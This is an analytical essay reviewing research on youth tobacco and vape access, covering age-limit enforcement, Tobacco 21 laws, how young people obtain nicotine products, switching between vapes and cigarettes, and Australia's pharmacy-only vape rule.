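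The result is shakier than the sample size suggests. Every student in a state was assigned the same compliance figure, so there were effectively only 36 observations of compliance. DiFranza and colleagues allowed for similarities among students in the same school but not among students in the same state, which probably made their estimate look too precise. Even so, it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). States that enforce the age limit strictly may also be places where smoking is unpopular anyway. The researchers reply that the result didn't change when they adjusted for price, which they treat as a measure of a state's attitude to tobacco. This answers the objection a little, but price is a crude measure of attitudes.

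They found no significant effect on whether students had ever tried smoking, and had not expected one. Beginners mostly get cigarettes from friends, and buy their own once they smoke every day. Richardson and colleagues summarise a study by Ross and colleagues that fits this pattern. In that study, compliance made more difference to students in the later stages of taking up smoking.

The quantities make this plausible. Someone who smokes five cigarettes a month can get them all from a generous friend. The teenagers interviewed in Massachusetts, most of them daily smokers, averaged 86 cigarettes a week, which is more than four packets. Few friends would give away that many, and finding someone to buy them every week takes effort. Daily smokers also supply many of the cigarettes that beginners borrow, so they may share less if buying becomes harder.

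The two sides' results are more compatible than their conclusions. If 8.9% of tenth graders smoked daily in 2003, a 20.8% reduction in the odds means that about 11% would have done so otherwise. A two-point fall would be well within the interval Fichtenberg and Glantz reported. They also pooled 30-day smoking, which generally counts a teenager who had one cigarette that month the same as one who smokes a packet a day, so it could easily miss an effect on daily smokers.

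### Who has the better case

DiFranza is right that a programme can't test the effect of cutting off cigarettes if it never cuts them off, but it is hard to decide which programmes did. Defenders of enforcement can point to 19 programmes that disrupted sales to minors, each followed by a fall in smoking in at least one group of young people. In many cases, though, the evidence of disruption was that fewer teenagers reported buying cigarettes, and that number falls whenever fewer teenagers smoke, for whatever reason. Selecting programmes by this measure therefore tends to select places where smoking fell, whether or not enforcement caused the fall.

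In the Netherlands, one of the supposed successes, the share of young people who smoked and bought their own tobacco fell from 13.5% to 6.4%, while smoking among 13- to 15-year-olds fell from 20.3% to 7.4%. If both figures describe the same age group, the share of young smokers who bought their own tobacco rose from two-thirds before enforcement to 86% afterwards. One would not expect that rise if it had become harder to buy tobacco from shops.

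It is unclear whether reduced access lowered tobacco use in Texas, although the evidence there looks stronger at first. Between 1998 and 1999, the share of middle school students who got tobacco from commercial sources fell by two-thirds, and tobacco use in that age group fell by 31%. Neither changed among high school students, which makes a general cause such as higher prices unlikely. But very few middle school students buy their own cigarettes, so it is odd that the benefit appeared among them. The CDC, the federal public health agency, cautioned about a fall of this kind that it was impossible to know whether reduced access had caused it.

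Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In Minnesota, researchers randomly chose one community from each of seven pairs to pass and enforce local laws. Teenagers there made fewer attempts to buy cigarettes, and daily smoking among eighth and tenth graders ended up 28% lower than in the comparison communities. The difference did not last in the longer follow-up, but by then the comparison communities had adopted similar measures.

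Enforcement that actually reaches the shops probably reduces daily smoking modestly, so on balance DiFranza has the better case on that point. The evidence that it stops teenagers from trying cigarettes is weak, which favors his opponents.

More recent data haven't settled the matter. *Impact of cigarette prices and age-of-sale policies on smoking prevalence among youth* (Teshima, Feliu and colleagues) compared 26 EU countries between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that a sales age of 18 changed smoking among 15- to 24-year-olds by +1.22 percentage points, with an interval from −3.30 to +5.74. The study was unlikely to find an effect, because it had no measure of enforcement, most of the countries already had the limit when it began, and most people in that age range are old enough to buy cigarettes anyway.

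### Who buys the cigarettes when shops refuse

Nuyts, Hewer and colleagues (2020), in *Youth Access to Cigarettes Across Seven European Countries*, asked teenagers how they got round the age limit. The researchers surveyed 4,104 students, mostly aged 14 to 16, in one city in each of the seven countries, and held group discussions with 319 adolescents.

In the Finnish city, where students believed that shops enforced the limit strictly, many didn't try to buy cigarettes from them. "I haven't even tried," one girl said. Of the students there who had smoked in the past month, 20% had bought cigarettes from friends, 12% had asked an adult they knew to buy some, and 8% had asked a stranger. In the Belgian city, only 1% had asked a stranger, and 45% had bought cigarettes in shops, compared with 3% to 24% in the other cities. Belgium's age limit was 16 at the time, so some of the shop purchases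 there may have been legal.

The researchers did not choose the schools at random, and students could name several sources, so these figures don't show how much smoking the age limit displaced. They do suggest that teenagers buy from shops where enforcement is lax and look for someone to buy for them where it is strict. Such a person is usually close by. In every city except the Finnish one, some students in the surveyed year groups were already old enough to buy cigarettes.

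*You do it through the grapevine*, a related European study, found that teenagers ask strangers to buy cigarettes for them less often than they ask older acquaintances or siblings, and that they need some skill in spotting which strangers will agree. The Finnish boys recommended asking alcoholics and drug addicts. Even so, when minors in an American experiment asked 1,285 adults to buy them cigarettes, 32% agreed. At that rate, a teenager who asks three people has about a two-in-three chance of getting a packet.

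An age check at the till controls only who buys the cigarettes. It works poorly when the people it excludes spend their days with people who can buy, because the legal buyer loses almost nothing by helping and one packet can supply several occasional smokers. With an age limit of 18, some high school students can legally buy cigarettes and pass them to younger classmates. In an unpublished survey of 539 American high school students, 90% of the adults who bought tobacco for minors were under 21. This was one of the main arguments for raising the age to 21, since few 15-year-olds have classmates that old.

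## Raising the tobacco age to 21

Tobacco 21 (T21) laws raise the minimum age for buying tobacco and vapes to 21. People aged 18 to 20 can no longer buy these products legally, and younger teenagers lose their closest legal buyers, 18-year-old schoolmates.

Those buyers matter because younger smokers get relatively few of their cigarettes from shops. *Do State Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* (Bryan, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in surveys from 1995 to 2009, over three-quarters of 16- and 17-year-old smokers usually got cigarettes some other way, such as borrowing them or paying someone else to buy them.

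A higher age limit can't completely stop teenagers from getting cigarettes through people they know. A 16-year-old can still ask an 18-year-old classmate, who may know a 21-year-old from work. But everyone in the chain has to agree, and an 18-year-old who depends on someone else for cigarettes has fewer to give away.

### From Needham to a national law

In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, forecast that a nationwide age limit of 21 would eventually reduce smoking by 12%. Among people born between 2000 and 2019, it expected about 223,000 fewer premature deaths and 4.2 million fewer years of life lost. *State and Territorial Laws Prohibiting Sales of Tobacco Products* (Marynak, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020) points out that this forecast was for a well-enforced law, and that the same report called the evidence on restricting young people's access "mixed".

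A newer forecast is more optimistic. HealthDay's *Early Adoption of Tobacco 21 Policies Can Avert Premature Mortality* (2024) gives its upper figure as 526,000 premature deaths averted by 2100. The collaborators included the Preventing Tobacco Addiction Foundation, which campaigns for T21. Such forecasts depend heavily on how many young people the law stops from smoking.

By 1920, at least 14 states had set the tobacco age at 21 or higher. Many states lowered their limits in the 1950s and 1960s after lobbying by the tobacco industry, and by the 1980s no state had a limit of 21. In a 1986 strategy paper, Philip Morris warned that going back to 21 could "gut our key young adult market".

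Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised its tobacco age back to 21 in 2005. By 2015, according to *Beyond Tobacco Prevention*, over 100 localities had such laws, 79 of them in Massachusetts. Hawaii became the first state to follow in January 2016, and California did so that June. By the time the federal law took effect on 20 December 2019, 19 states and Washington, D.C., had passed their own, though several of these were not yet in force. Tobacco companies had by then come to support the higher age, perhaps because they hoped to avoid restrictions on flavoured vapes.

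Researchers can say much more about these state laws than about the federal one, because the federal law took effect everywhere at once and the Covid-19 pandemic followed within weeks.

### Smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds

The first broad study of the state laws is easy to count twice because it exists as both a working paper by Bryan and colleagues and a journal article, *Do tobacco 21 laws work?* (2023). Later papers cite it under either Bryan's name or Hansen's.

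The study used a national telephone survey from 2009 to 2019 and a difference-in-differences design. It counted people as smokers if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and still smoked at least some days. After a state raised the age to 21, smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds fell by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points relative to other states (a 22% to 34% reduction), depending on which other policies the researchers adjusted for. Smoking did not change significantly among people aged 21 to 28, who could still legally buy tobacco, which makes it less likely that a broader decline in smoking in those states explains the result. However, most of the 17 states had less than a year of data after their law took effect, so the study mainly measures the immediate response.

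Raising the age to 21 reduced smoking by 6.0 to 7.6 percentage points among 18-year-olds, but by only 1.5 to 2.7 points among 19- and 20-year-olds. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the older group is more likely to be at work or college, where they have friends over 21, while many 18-year-olds are still at school. If so, raising the age only to 19 might have achieved much of the benefit.

*Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales* (Abouk, De and Pesko, 2024) used data from the Monitoring the Future school survey. Among 12th graders, who are mostly 17 or 18, the share who had smoked in the past month fell by 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth. Vaping fell by 7.7 points, or more than half. When the researchers grouped students by how much they had ever smoked, they found a clear effect only on the number who had smoked once or twice.

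DiFranza's work on enforcing the age limit of 18 found nearly the reverse, with an effect on daily smoking but none on trying cigarettes. One possible explanation is that a T21 law stops an 18-year-old from buying a packet out of curiosity, while a regular smoker of the same age makes the effort to find another source. But Bryan and colleagues found that daily smoking also fell among 18- to 20-year-olds, by 1.6 to 2.4 points, so it is unclear whether the laws mostly affect experimenters.

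Both studies compared different people in different years. *The Effects of Tobacco 21 Laws on Smoking and Vaping* (Cotti, DeCicca and Nesson, 2024) instead used a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2013 and 2019, and looked at how each person's answers changed once a state law applied. Smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds fell by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, a relative drop of 10% to 14%. Vaping showed no statistically significant fall in the whole group.

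Reviews of the wider literature are more cautious. Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, examined 23 studies and rated the evidence for less smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds as moderate. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, pooled four studies and found a fall of one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a three-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. That average covers everyone aged 11 to 20, including many children who would not have smoked anyway. Two of the four studies are those by Abouk and Cotti, so the pooled result is hardly independent of them.

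Davies and colleagues found that only 18% of analyses of a single law showed a significant fall in smoking, compared with 71% of those covering several laws. One analysis of New York City found more smoking among high school students after the city raised the tobacco age, though the reviewers thought the analysis had a serious risk of bias.

One problem with local laws is that young people can shop in the next town. *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* (Agaku, Nkosi and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of metropolitan areas by Friedman and Wu, which found that smoking fell by 3.1 points where T21 laws covered the whole area and by 1.2 points where they covered only part. This gap could arise even if no young smokers travelled, because a law that applies to fewer people would have a smaller average effect. But Abouk and colleagues also found larger effects from state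 laws than from local ones, as one would expect if some people do travel.

### Whether younger teenagers lost their suppliers

Campaigners' most encouraging figures came from Needham, where smoking among high school students fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, while in nearby communities it fell only from 14.8% to 12.0%. Since most high school students are under 18 and couldn't legally buy cigarettes before the change either, a fall this large suggests that the law affected more than the 18- to 20-year-olds it directly targeted.

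The evidence still comes from only one town, and Davies and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as critical, their worst grade. An 18-year-old in Needham could legally buy cigarettes in a neighbouring town, so it is a little surprising that the local law had such a large effect. Li and colleagues note that Needham's advantage over its neighbours shrank after five years, perhaps because smoking there was already too low to fall much further.

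The state laws allow a better test of whether 18-year-olds had been supplying their schoolmates. If they had, smoking should fall most among students just below 18 and less among younger students, who rarely mix with 18-year-olds. In school surveys, Bryan and colleagues found that smoking fell by 2.8 percentage points among 16- and 17-year-olds, roughly a fifth of the usual rate, and hardly changed among 13- to 15-year-olds.

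This fits the idea of removing suppliers, but there are other explanations. A 16-year-old with a false ID can more easily pass for 18 than for 21. Younger students may also copy 18-year-olds, and smoke less when fewer of them smoke. Vaping did not fall among 16- and 17-year-olds, although vapes are easy to share and 18-year-olds were buying fewer of them.

Other studies give less support. Cotti and colleagues found no fall in smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds. Two studies in the Davies review, which each surveyed more than two million students in grades 7, 9 and 11, found almost no change in the odds of smoking. Both pooled the three grades, so their averages could hide a modest fall among 11th graders. Davies and colleagues rated the evidence for 11- to 17-year-olds as low quality. Some 16- and 17-year-olds probably did smoke less because the people who supplied them could no longer buy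 tobacco, but no study has shown this conclusively.

### What urine tests and sales records add

All of these falls in smoking were measured from what young people told interviewers. A new age limit may make 18-year-olds less willing to admit to smoking, and the data would then show a fall even if they smoked as much as before.

The survey that Cotti and colleagues used also collected urine from some of its adult participants. The laboratory measured two substances:

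- **Cotinine** is what the body makes from nicotine. It rises after someone smokes, vapes or uses a nicotine patch, and about half of it is gone within a day.
- **NNAL** comes from a cancer-causing chemical in tobacco. Vapes contain very little of that chemical, and NNAL stays in the body for weeks, so it is a better sign of smoking.

If fewer people smoked, both cotinine and NNAL should fall. Cotinine fell after the T21 laws, but the evidence that NNAL fell was much weaker, and only one estimate came close to statistical significance (p = 0.067). Cotti and colleagues checked whether people had kept their NNAL high by switching to other tobacco products, such as cigars or chewing tobacco, but accounting for this made almost no difference to the results. When the researchers used a method better suited to laws that start on different dates, neither substance fell significantly.

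These mixed results are weak evidence that smoking stayed the same. Only about 3,200 people aged 18 to 25 gave usable samples, too few to reliably detect a fall of two or three percentage points. Even self-reported smoking did not fall significantly in this group as a whole.

The researchers then looked at people whose NNAL was high enough that they were almost certainly smokers, and checked whether they had told the interviewer they smoked. After a T21 law, the share of 18- to 20-year-olds in this group who admitted smoking fell by 70 to 74 percentage points.

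A figure that large can't be right for young smokers in general. If seven in ten had begun to hide their smoking, reported smoking would have fallen by around 70%, but in the full survey it fell by 10% to 14%. The sample for this test was very small, as the researchers stress. Still, far less dishonesty could explain the fall in the full survey. If one smoker in eight started to deny smoking, reported smoking would fall by 12.5% even if nobody had quit.

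Sales records avoid this problem because they don't depend on people answering honestly. Abouk and colleagues used scanner data from 26,269 shops between 2012 and 2019 and found that cigarette sales fell by 7.1% after the age went up. In the quarter of counties with the highest share of people under 21, cigarette sales fell by 12.4% and vape sales fell by 69.3%.

The vape figure is probably too high. The researchers analysed the logarithm of sales and appear to have read the results directly as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but a drop of 0.693 in the logarithm is a fall of 50%, not 69.3%. Cotti and colleagues describe the same finding as a fall of nearly 50%.

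Under-21s also probably don't account for the whole 12.4% fall in cigarette sales, because they are a small minority of smokers, even in the youngest counties. Bryan's telephone survey found that 18- to 20-year-olds were only about half as likely to smoke as people in their mid-twenties. Something else may have been reducing sales in those counties at the same time. The data also cover only 2% of convenience store purchases and leave out vape shops and online sellers. And if a 19-year-old drives to another state for cigarettes, local sales fall but smoking doesn't. The sales figures therefore make it more believable that young people bought less, but don't show how much less they smoked.

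### How shops and police applied the laws

A T21 law has little effect if shops ignore it. Abouk and colleagues studied smokers in 12th grade who had recently tried to buy cigarettes from a shop or petrol station. After the law, the share who failed to buy any rose by nearly 19 percentage points among those aged 18 and over, but did not change among those under 18. Shops seem to have begun refusing some of the customers newly covered by the law without becoming stricter with under-18s, to whom sales were already illegal.

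Agaku and colleagues found that illegal sales to minors were still a serious problem in 2020, the first year of the federal law. In a national survey of middle and high school students, only 17.0% of those who had tried to buy cigarettes in the past month said a seller had refused because of their age, up from 14.2% in 2018. Most of these students were under 18, and selling cigarettes to people that young had been illegal for decades.

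The 17% figure may overstate how lax shops were. Students could answer that they had not tried to buy cigarettes, that nobody had refused them because of their age, or that somebody had. A student who had never tried could truthfully choose "nobody refused", and the researchers would have counted that as a successful purchase.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that buying tobacco in shops had become a little harder. The share of students who thought it was easy for people their age to buy it in a shop fell from 67.2% in 2019 to 58.9% in 2020. The share who thought it was easy to buy online barely changed, from 86.6% to 85.8%, so many students who thought shops were difficult still believed they could easily buy tobacco online.

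Federal enforcement was slow to start. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not fully enforce the new age until it published a final rule, which it still had not done by November 2022. Meanwhile, states kept passing their own T21 laws.

Of the 19 state laws passed by December 2019, 13 included penalties, such as fines or community service, for young people who bought, used or possessed tobacco. The federal law has no such penalties. *Tobacco 21 Laws and Youth Tobacco Use* (Friedman and Pesko, 2024) found that T21 laws reduced smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds, but had weaker effects where they penalised young people.

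Dishonest answers are unlikely to explain this, because the threat of a fine should make young people more inclined to hide their smoking, which would make the law look more effective. A better explanation may be that states with penalties put less effort into policing shops. Marynak and colleagues cite a warning from the US Surgeon General that bills backed by the tobacco industry tended to punish young buyers and leave enforcement to agencies without the means to do it. If so, the penalties could be a sign of a weak law rather than the cause of its weakness. Li and colleagues describe a study that fits this view. It found no overall effect of state T21 laws on teenage smoking, but less smoking under laws that required shops to hold a licence, punished violations and let towns pass stricter rules.

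### How much use changed source

Displacement is easiest to assess for vaping, because Bryan and colleagues had figures for all 18-year-old high school students, including those who didn't vape. The 1990s figures on where teenagers got cigarettes covered only smokers.

Between 2017 and 2019, vaping among these students rose from 17.6% to 23.6% in states that introduced T21 laws, and from 20.6% to 30.8% in states that had no such law. Vaping in the T21 states was therefore 4.2 percentage points lower than if it had risen as much as in the other states. The share of students who usually bought their own vapes in shops was 6.3 points lower, and the share who borrowed them or got them from an adult was 2.5 points higher.

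If shop buying fell by 6.3 points but total vaping fell by only 4.2, the other 2.1 points must have moved to other sources. About a third of the lost shop purchases therefore changed source, and two-thirds ended or never began. These shares are rough because they come from two rounds of a survey and a small number of states.

The results for cigarettes were quite different. Cotti and colleagues asked smokers whether they usually bought their own cigarettes, and in which state. Before the laws, 89% of smokers aged 18 to 20 bought their own, and 86% did so in their home state. The laws reduced the first share by about 33 percentage points and the second by about 44.

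Those are shares of the people who still smoked, so they need combining with the fall in smoking itself. Suppose that 100 people aged 18 to 20 would have smoked without the law, and take the study's larger estimate of a 14% fall:

| Usual source of cigarettes | Without the law | With the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought their own in their home state | 86 | 36 |
| Bought their own in another state | 3 | 12 |
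| Got them from someone else | 11 | 38 |
| Did not smoke | 0 | 14 |

The law stopped 50 people from buying tobacco in their home state. Of these, 14 (28%) gave up or never started. The other 36 (72%) changed source, with nine going to another state and 27 relying on someone else. Another 36 people kept buying in their home state despite the law.

Several things could explain the difference between vapes and cigarettes. The vaping figures are for 18-year-olds at school, who know few people over 21, while the smoking figures include 20-year-olds with jobs and older friends. Many of the smokers were probably already addicted, so they had more reason to look for another supplier. Someone who has to ask a friend for every packet may also smoke less than before, but the table wouldn't show this because it counts people rather than cigarettes.

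Young people could get around a state's age limit by buying in another state only while that state still sold to 18-year-olds. The federal law ended that in principle, so more of the displacement should now go through friends and through shops that ignore the age limit. Young people showed little sign of turning to other drugs instead. Bryan and colleagues found that marijuana use among 18-year-old students fell by 3 to 5 points after the T21 laws.

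More recent figures on vaping are harder to interpret. In Monitoring the Future surveys up to 2022, counties where T21 laws covered everyone had lower vape use than other counties, by 1.8 percentage points among eighth graders and 2.7 among 12th graders. There was no clear difference in how many students had just started vaping. The 12th-grade difference is about a third of the fall that Abouk and colleagues found in earlier years of the survey.

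*Changes in Youth Tobacco Product Access After Federal Tobacco 21 Legislation* (Detiege, 2026), a short conference abstract, reports that among young people who vaped, the odds of getting vapes from a shop rather than elsewhere were three times as high in 2021–2025 as in 2018–2019. Getting them from friends and other social sources had become less common. These findings seem to contradict the whole idea of T21.

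This could mean that shops replaced friends as suppliers, or that teenagers who used to borrow vapes stopped vaping when their friends could no longer buy them, which would make shop customers a larger share of those who still vaped. Vaping also fell a great deal. Nearly 28% of high school students vaped in 2019, compared with 5.2% of middle and high school students combined in 2025, so the number buying from shops probably fell even though their share rose. The abstract compares only before and after T21, with no group that the law didn't cover, so it can't show what T21 contributed to these changes.

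Some of those who quit or never started might have been waiting until they turned 21. Cotti and colleagues studied people aged 21 to 25 who had neither smoked nor vaped when the survey began. Those who had spent some time under a T21 law before turning 21 were over three percentage points less likely to have started smoking than similar people elsewhere, and the same was true of vaping. The laws so far seem to have done more than delay the first cigarette, although nobody in this group had been past the age limit for more than about three and a half years. Even a delay may help, because *Onset of Regular Smoking Before Age 21 and Subsequent Nicotine Dependence* found that people who began smoking regularly at 18 to 20 were more dependent on nicotine, and less likely to quit, than those who began later. But people prone to addiction may also start younger, so the later start may not explain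 the whole difference.

T21 laws probably reduced smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by 10–20%, allowing for some dishonest answers. Far more of them kept smoking but got their cigarettes elsewhere. If half of the 14 people in the table who said they didn't smoke were hiding it, only about one in seven of the lost home-state purchases led to someone not smoking.

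## Illegal vapes and switching between nicotine products

People who can't buy a nicotine product legally can get it through friends, from shops in another state, or from sellers who ignore the law. They can also switch to a different product, which is a particular worry when vapes are restricted, because the obvious alternative is cigarettes.

### Do age limits on vapes make teenagers smoke?

American states began to ban vape sales to minors in 2010, and a federal rule banned them nationwide in 2016. *How do Electronic Cigarettes affect Adolescent Smoking?* (Friedman, 2015) compared states with and without a ban and estimated that the bans raised recent smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by one percentage point. The published version put the rise at 0.9 points, enough to cancel 70% of the usual two-year fall in teenage smoking. Later studies by Pesko and colleagues (2016) and Dave and colleagues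 (2019) also found that smoking rose. *Bans on electronic cigarette sales to minors and smoking* (Abouk and Adams, 2017) instead found that smoking fell among high school seniors, and that vaping apparently fell too.

Begh, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, reviewed all four studies and rated their risk of bias:

| Study | Survey years | Estimated effect of the age limit | Risk of bias |
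| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman | 2002–2013 | 0.9 points more recent smoking at ages 12–17 | Moderate |
| Pesko and colleagues | 2007–2013 | 3.1 points more smoking among adolescents | Moderate |
| Dave and colleagues | 2005–2015 | 0.7 points more starting to smoke before 18 | Moderate |
| Abouk and Adams | 2007–2014 | 2.0 points less smoking among 12th graders | Critical |

The studies that found more smoking were rated higher, and the wider literature supports them. Of 21 studies of policies that affect the availability of vapes, including taxes and bans, 12 found significantly more smoking where vapes were harder to get, and two found significantly less. But Begh and colleagues rate the evidence as very low certainty, and Pesko co-wrote both their review and several of the studies in it.

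"More smoking" here means a slower decline. Glantz (2015), in *Putting the recent Yale study of e-cigarette minimum purchase age laws*, notes that smoking was falling in every state in Friedman's data. Glantz had also co-written the meta-analysis that found no effect from enforcing the cigarette age limit. The early estimates also look large. Vaping among American teenagers took off only in about 2014, after Friedman's and Pesko's data end, so a law against selling vapes could have pushed few teenagers from vaping to cigarettes. Pesko's interval runs from 0.2 to 6.0 points, and the true rise, if there was one, is probably near the bottom of that range.

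Both results could still be right, because a vape ban affects teenagers in different ways. Some would smoke if they couldn't vape. Others wouldn't otherwise smoke, but might start after getting used to nicotine from a vape. Suppose a law stops 100 teenagers from vaping, and that vaping would have led ten of them to smoke. If 20 of the others take up cigarettes instead, the law results in ten more smokers, but if only five do, it results in five fewer.

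Friedman's dissertation, as Begh and colleagues summarise it, sorted teenagers by how likely they were to smoke. As vape sales grew, smoking fell among those with a medium or high likelihood and hardly changed among the rest. This supports the idea that vapes replaced cigarettes, although smoking was also falling for other reasons over the same years. Many studies have found that teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but this may be because the same teenagers are drawn to both.

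The studies sampled different mixes of teenagers. Abouk and Adams studied 12th graders, many of whom were already 18 and could still buy vapes legally in most states. Shops that began checking ID for vapes may also have become stricter about cigarettes, which would reduce smoking even if every teenager saw the two as interchangeable. Dave and colleagues found no sign that the extra smoking lasted once teenagers were old enough to buy vapes, so the harm may have been temporary.

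### When the substitute is more harmful

Several states have banned the sale of flavoured vapes to adults as well as minors. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) analysed telephone surveys of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29, conducted from 2016 to 2023. Relative to states without restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.0) and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4). For every 100 fewer daily vapers, there were about 61 more daily smokers.

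To compare the two, one needs to know how much worse smoking is. The researchers cite a survey in which the average expert put vaping's effect on healthy life expectancy at 37% of smoking's. A smoker then does 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, times as much harm to their health as a vaper, so the harm weight *h_s* is 2.7. Per unit of vaping harm that the restriction removes, the change is

1 − 0.61 × 2.7 ≈ −0.65.

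The restriction removes 100 units of harm from vaping and adds about 165 from smoking. The median expert's figure of 25% gives an *h_s* of 4 and raises the added harm to about 244. The restriction would leave total harm unchanged if smoking were 1.6 times as harmful as vaping. These calculations assume that each extra smoker would otherwise have vaped, but some had probably been doing both.

The calculation depends heavily on the 2.2-point rise in smoking, which is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied six states with flavour restrictions and estimated that smaller access to flavours left smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds 3.2 points higher in 2023 than it would otherwise have been. Smoking fell from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023 in those states, and from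 12.1% to 6.3% elsewhere. The estimate assumes that, without the restrictions, smoking would have fallen by the same number of percentage points in both groups. That would have left the six states at about 0.9%, which is implausibly low. If smoking would instead have fallen by the same proportion in both groups, the restrictions would account for only about 0.3 points.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking in those states may have been nearing the lowest level it could reach. Friedman and colleagues tried to address this by dropping the ten states with the most smoking, and still found a rise. Some switching from vapes to cigarettes therefore seems likely, but perhaps not enough to outweigh the fall in vaping. Among high school students, Cheng and colleagues found that smoking was 1.8 points higher in 2021 and not significantly different in 2023, and that vaping did not fall significantly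 in either year.

### Disposable vapes in the United States

US law requires FDA authorisation before a vape can be sold. In February 2020 the agency began acting against flavoured cartridges, the refills for devices such as Juul, but not against flavoured disposables, which also lacked authorisation. According to *e-Cigarette Tobacco Flavors, Public Health, and Toxicity*, disposables' share of units sold grew from 29.9% to 49.6% by July 2022.

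So teenagers had a close substitute, often in the same shop. *Underage Youth Continue to Obtain E-Cigarettes from Retail Sources in 2022* (Do, Aarvig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,296 vapers aged 15 to 20. Disposables were the most common device, at 45.7%, and half of their users had got their latest device from a shop or website. Those sellers were breaking the age limit, and often also selling an unauthorised product.

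Teenage vaping fell even as disposables took a larger share of the teenage market. In states without flavour restrictions, the share of high school students who vaped fell from 24.6% in 2019 to 17.2% in 2023. It might have fallen faster without disposables.

Friends are still the main source for underage users. Graham-DeMello, Hoek and Drew (2023), in *How do underage youth access e-cigarettes*, reviewed 17 studies, 14 of them American. Social supply was the most common route in eight of the ten directly comparable surveys, with a weighted average of 75%. Commercial sources came second in five of those eight, with an average of 30%. The averages add up to more than 100% because they come from different sets of surveys. In one survey, 73% of young vapers had borrowed someone else's device in the past month, even though most owned one. The only survey in which commercial sources ranked first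 was limited to device owners, so it excluded teenagers who only borrow.

These figures show only who gave or sold the vape to the underage user. A 15-year-old who borrows an unauthorised disposable from a friend counts as social supply, but the friend may have bought it from an illegal seller. Despite the 75% figure, illegal sellers may therefore be the original source of more than a quarter of the vapes that minors use, and closing them down could also leave friends with fewer to share.

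Half of the studies in the review began collecting data in 2017 or earlier, before the federal T21 law. *Trends in E-Cigarette and Tobacco Cigarette Purchasing Behaviors by Youth* (Roberson, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) has later figures for 16- to 19-year-olds who had bought a vape in the past year. In the United States, the share who had bought one from friends, relatives or other people rose from 24.9% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2022, with much smaller rises in Canada and England. The American rise would be expected if T21 had stopped some teenagers from buying in shops, but the trend was not statistically significant. The conference abstract that reported a shift towards shops also counted borrowed vapes, so both findings could be true if teenagers borrowed less and a larger share of those who bought vapes bought them from other people.

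Restricting a route that few people use achieves little. Only 2.1% of the young vapers in Do's survey had bought their latest device online. *The Effect of Online Sales Bans on E-Cigarette Use* (Courtemanche, Dave and colleagues, 2026) found that state bans on online sales between 2013 and 2023 had minimal effects on youth vaping.

### Australia confines vapes to pharmacies

On 1 July 2024 Australia banned all shops except pharmacies from selling vapes. Pharmacies can sell only reusable vapes in plain packaging, in mint, menthol or tobacco flavour. Before the ban, other shops could sell nicotine-free vapes, and smugglers exploited this by leaving nicotine off the label.

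The government also appointed a commissioner to coordinate action against illegal tobacco and vapes. The commissioner's *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) estimates that 95.7% of the vape market was illegal. The estimate comes from a March 2025 survey of 4,000 nicotine users, which classed a vape as illegal if it was disposable, had a banned flavour or came from somewhere other than a pharmacy.

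This means sales moved almost entirely to illegal sellers, but vaping among young adults still fell. Quit's *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026) reports from the national drug survey that current vaping among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 20.6% in 2022–23 to 14.0% in 2025, a drop of about a third. Nearly all of those who still vape presumably buy illegally. There is no comparison group, so the pharmacy rule may not have caused the whole drop. Much of the market was also illegal before the rule, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

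Australians didn't obviously switch to cigarettes either. The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) reports that smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds also fell, to 6.1%. This is reassuring, but smoking may still have fallen more slowly than it would have otherwise, which is the kind of effect the American studies estimated.

Wastewater data are less encouraging. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated from wastewater samples that the country consumed almost 40% more nicotine in 2025 than in 2017, while its population grew by 14%, an increase of over 20% per person. The tobacco-control researcher Simon Chapman replies, quoting the bureau, that wastewater can't identify which products the nicotine came from. Surveys count users rather than quantity, so both sources could be right if fewer people are each taking in more nicotine, perhaps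 from strong disposables or nicotine pouches. Some people may also be hiding illegal vaping from interviewers. Most of the increase came after 2021, and the pharmacy rule began only in mid-2024, so the total can't show the rule's effect.

### The sales rule and the tobacco tax

According to AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*, the bureau also estimated that the illegal share of all nicotine rose from 12% in 2017 to 80% in 2025. This figure combines two markets that are illegal for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to blame the rise on the vape rule.

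Adults can buy cigarettes in ordinary shops, so smugglers compete mainly on price. The Kyabram Free Press' *Tobacco tax cut lit up as black market trade solution* reports that the tax tripled in a decade to A$1.52 a cigarette. A legal packet of 25 now costs over A$50, and an illegal one less than half that. Vapes carry no such tax. The ITEC Commissioner concludes that price doesn't seem to drive the illegal vape trade, because illegal vapes differ too much from those sold in pharmacies. People who want a fruit-flavoured disposable can't buy one legally.

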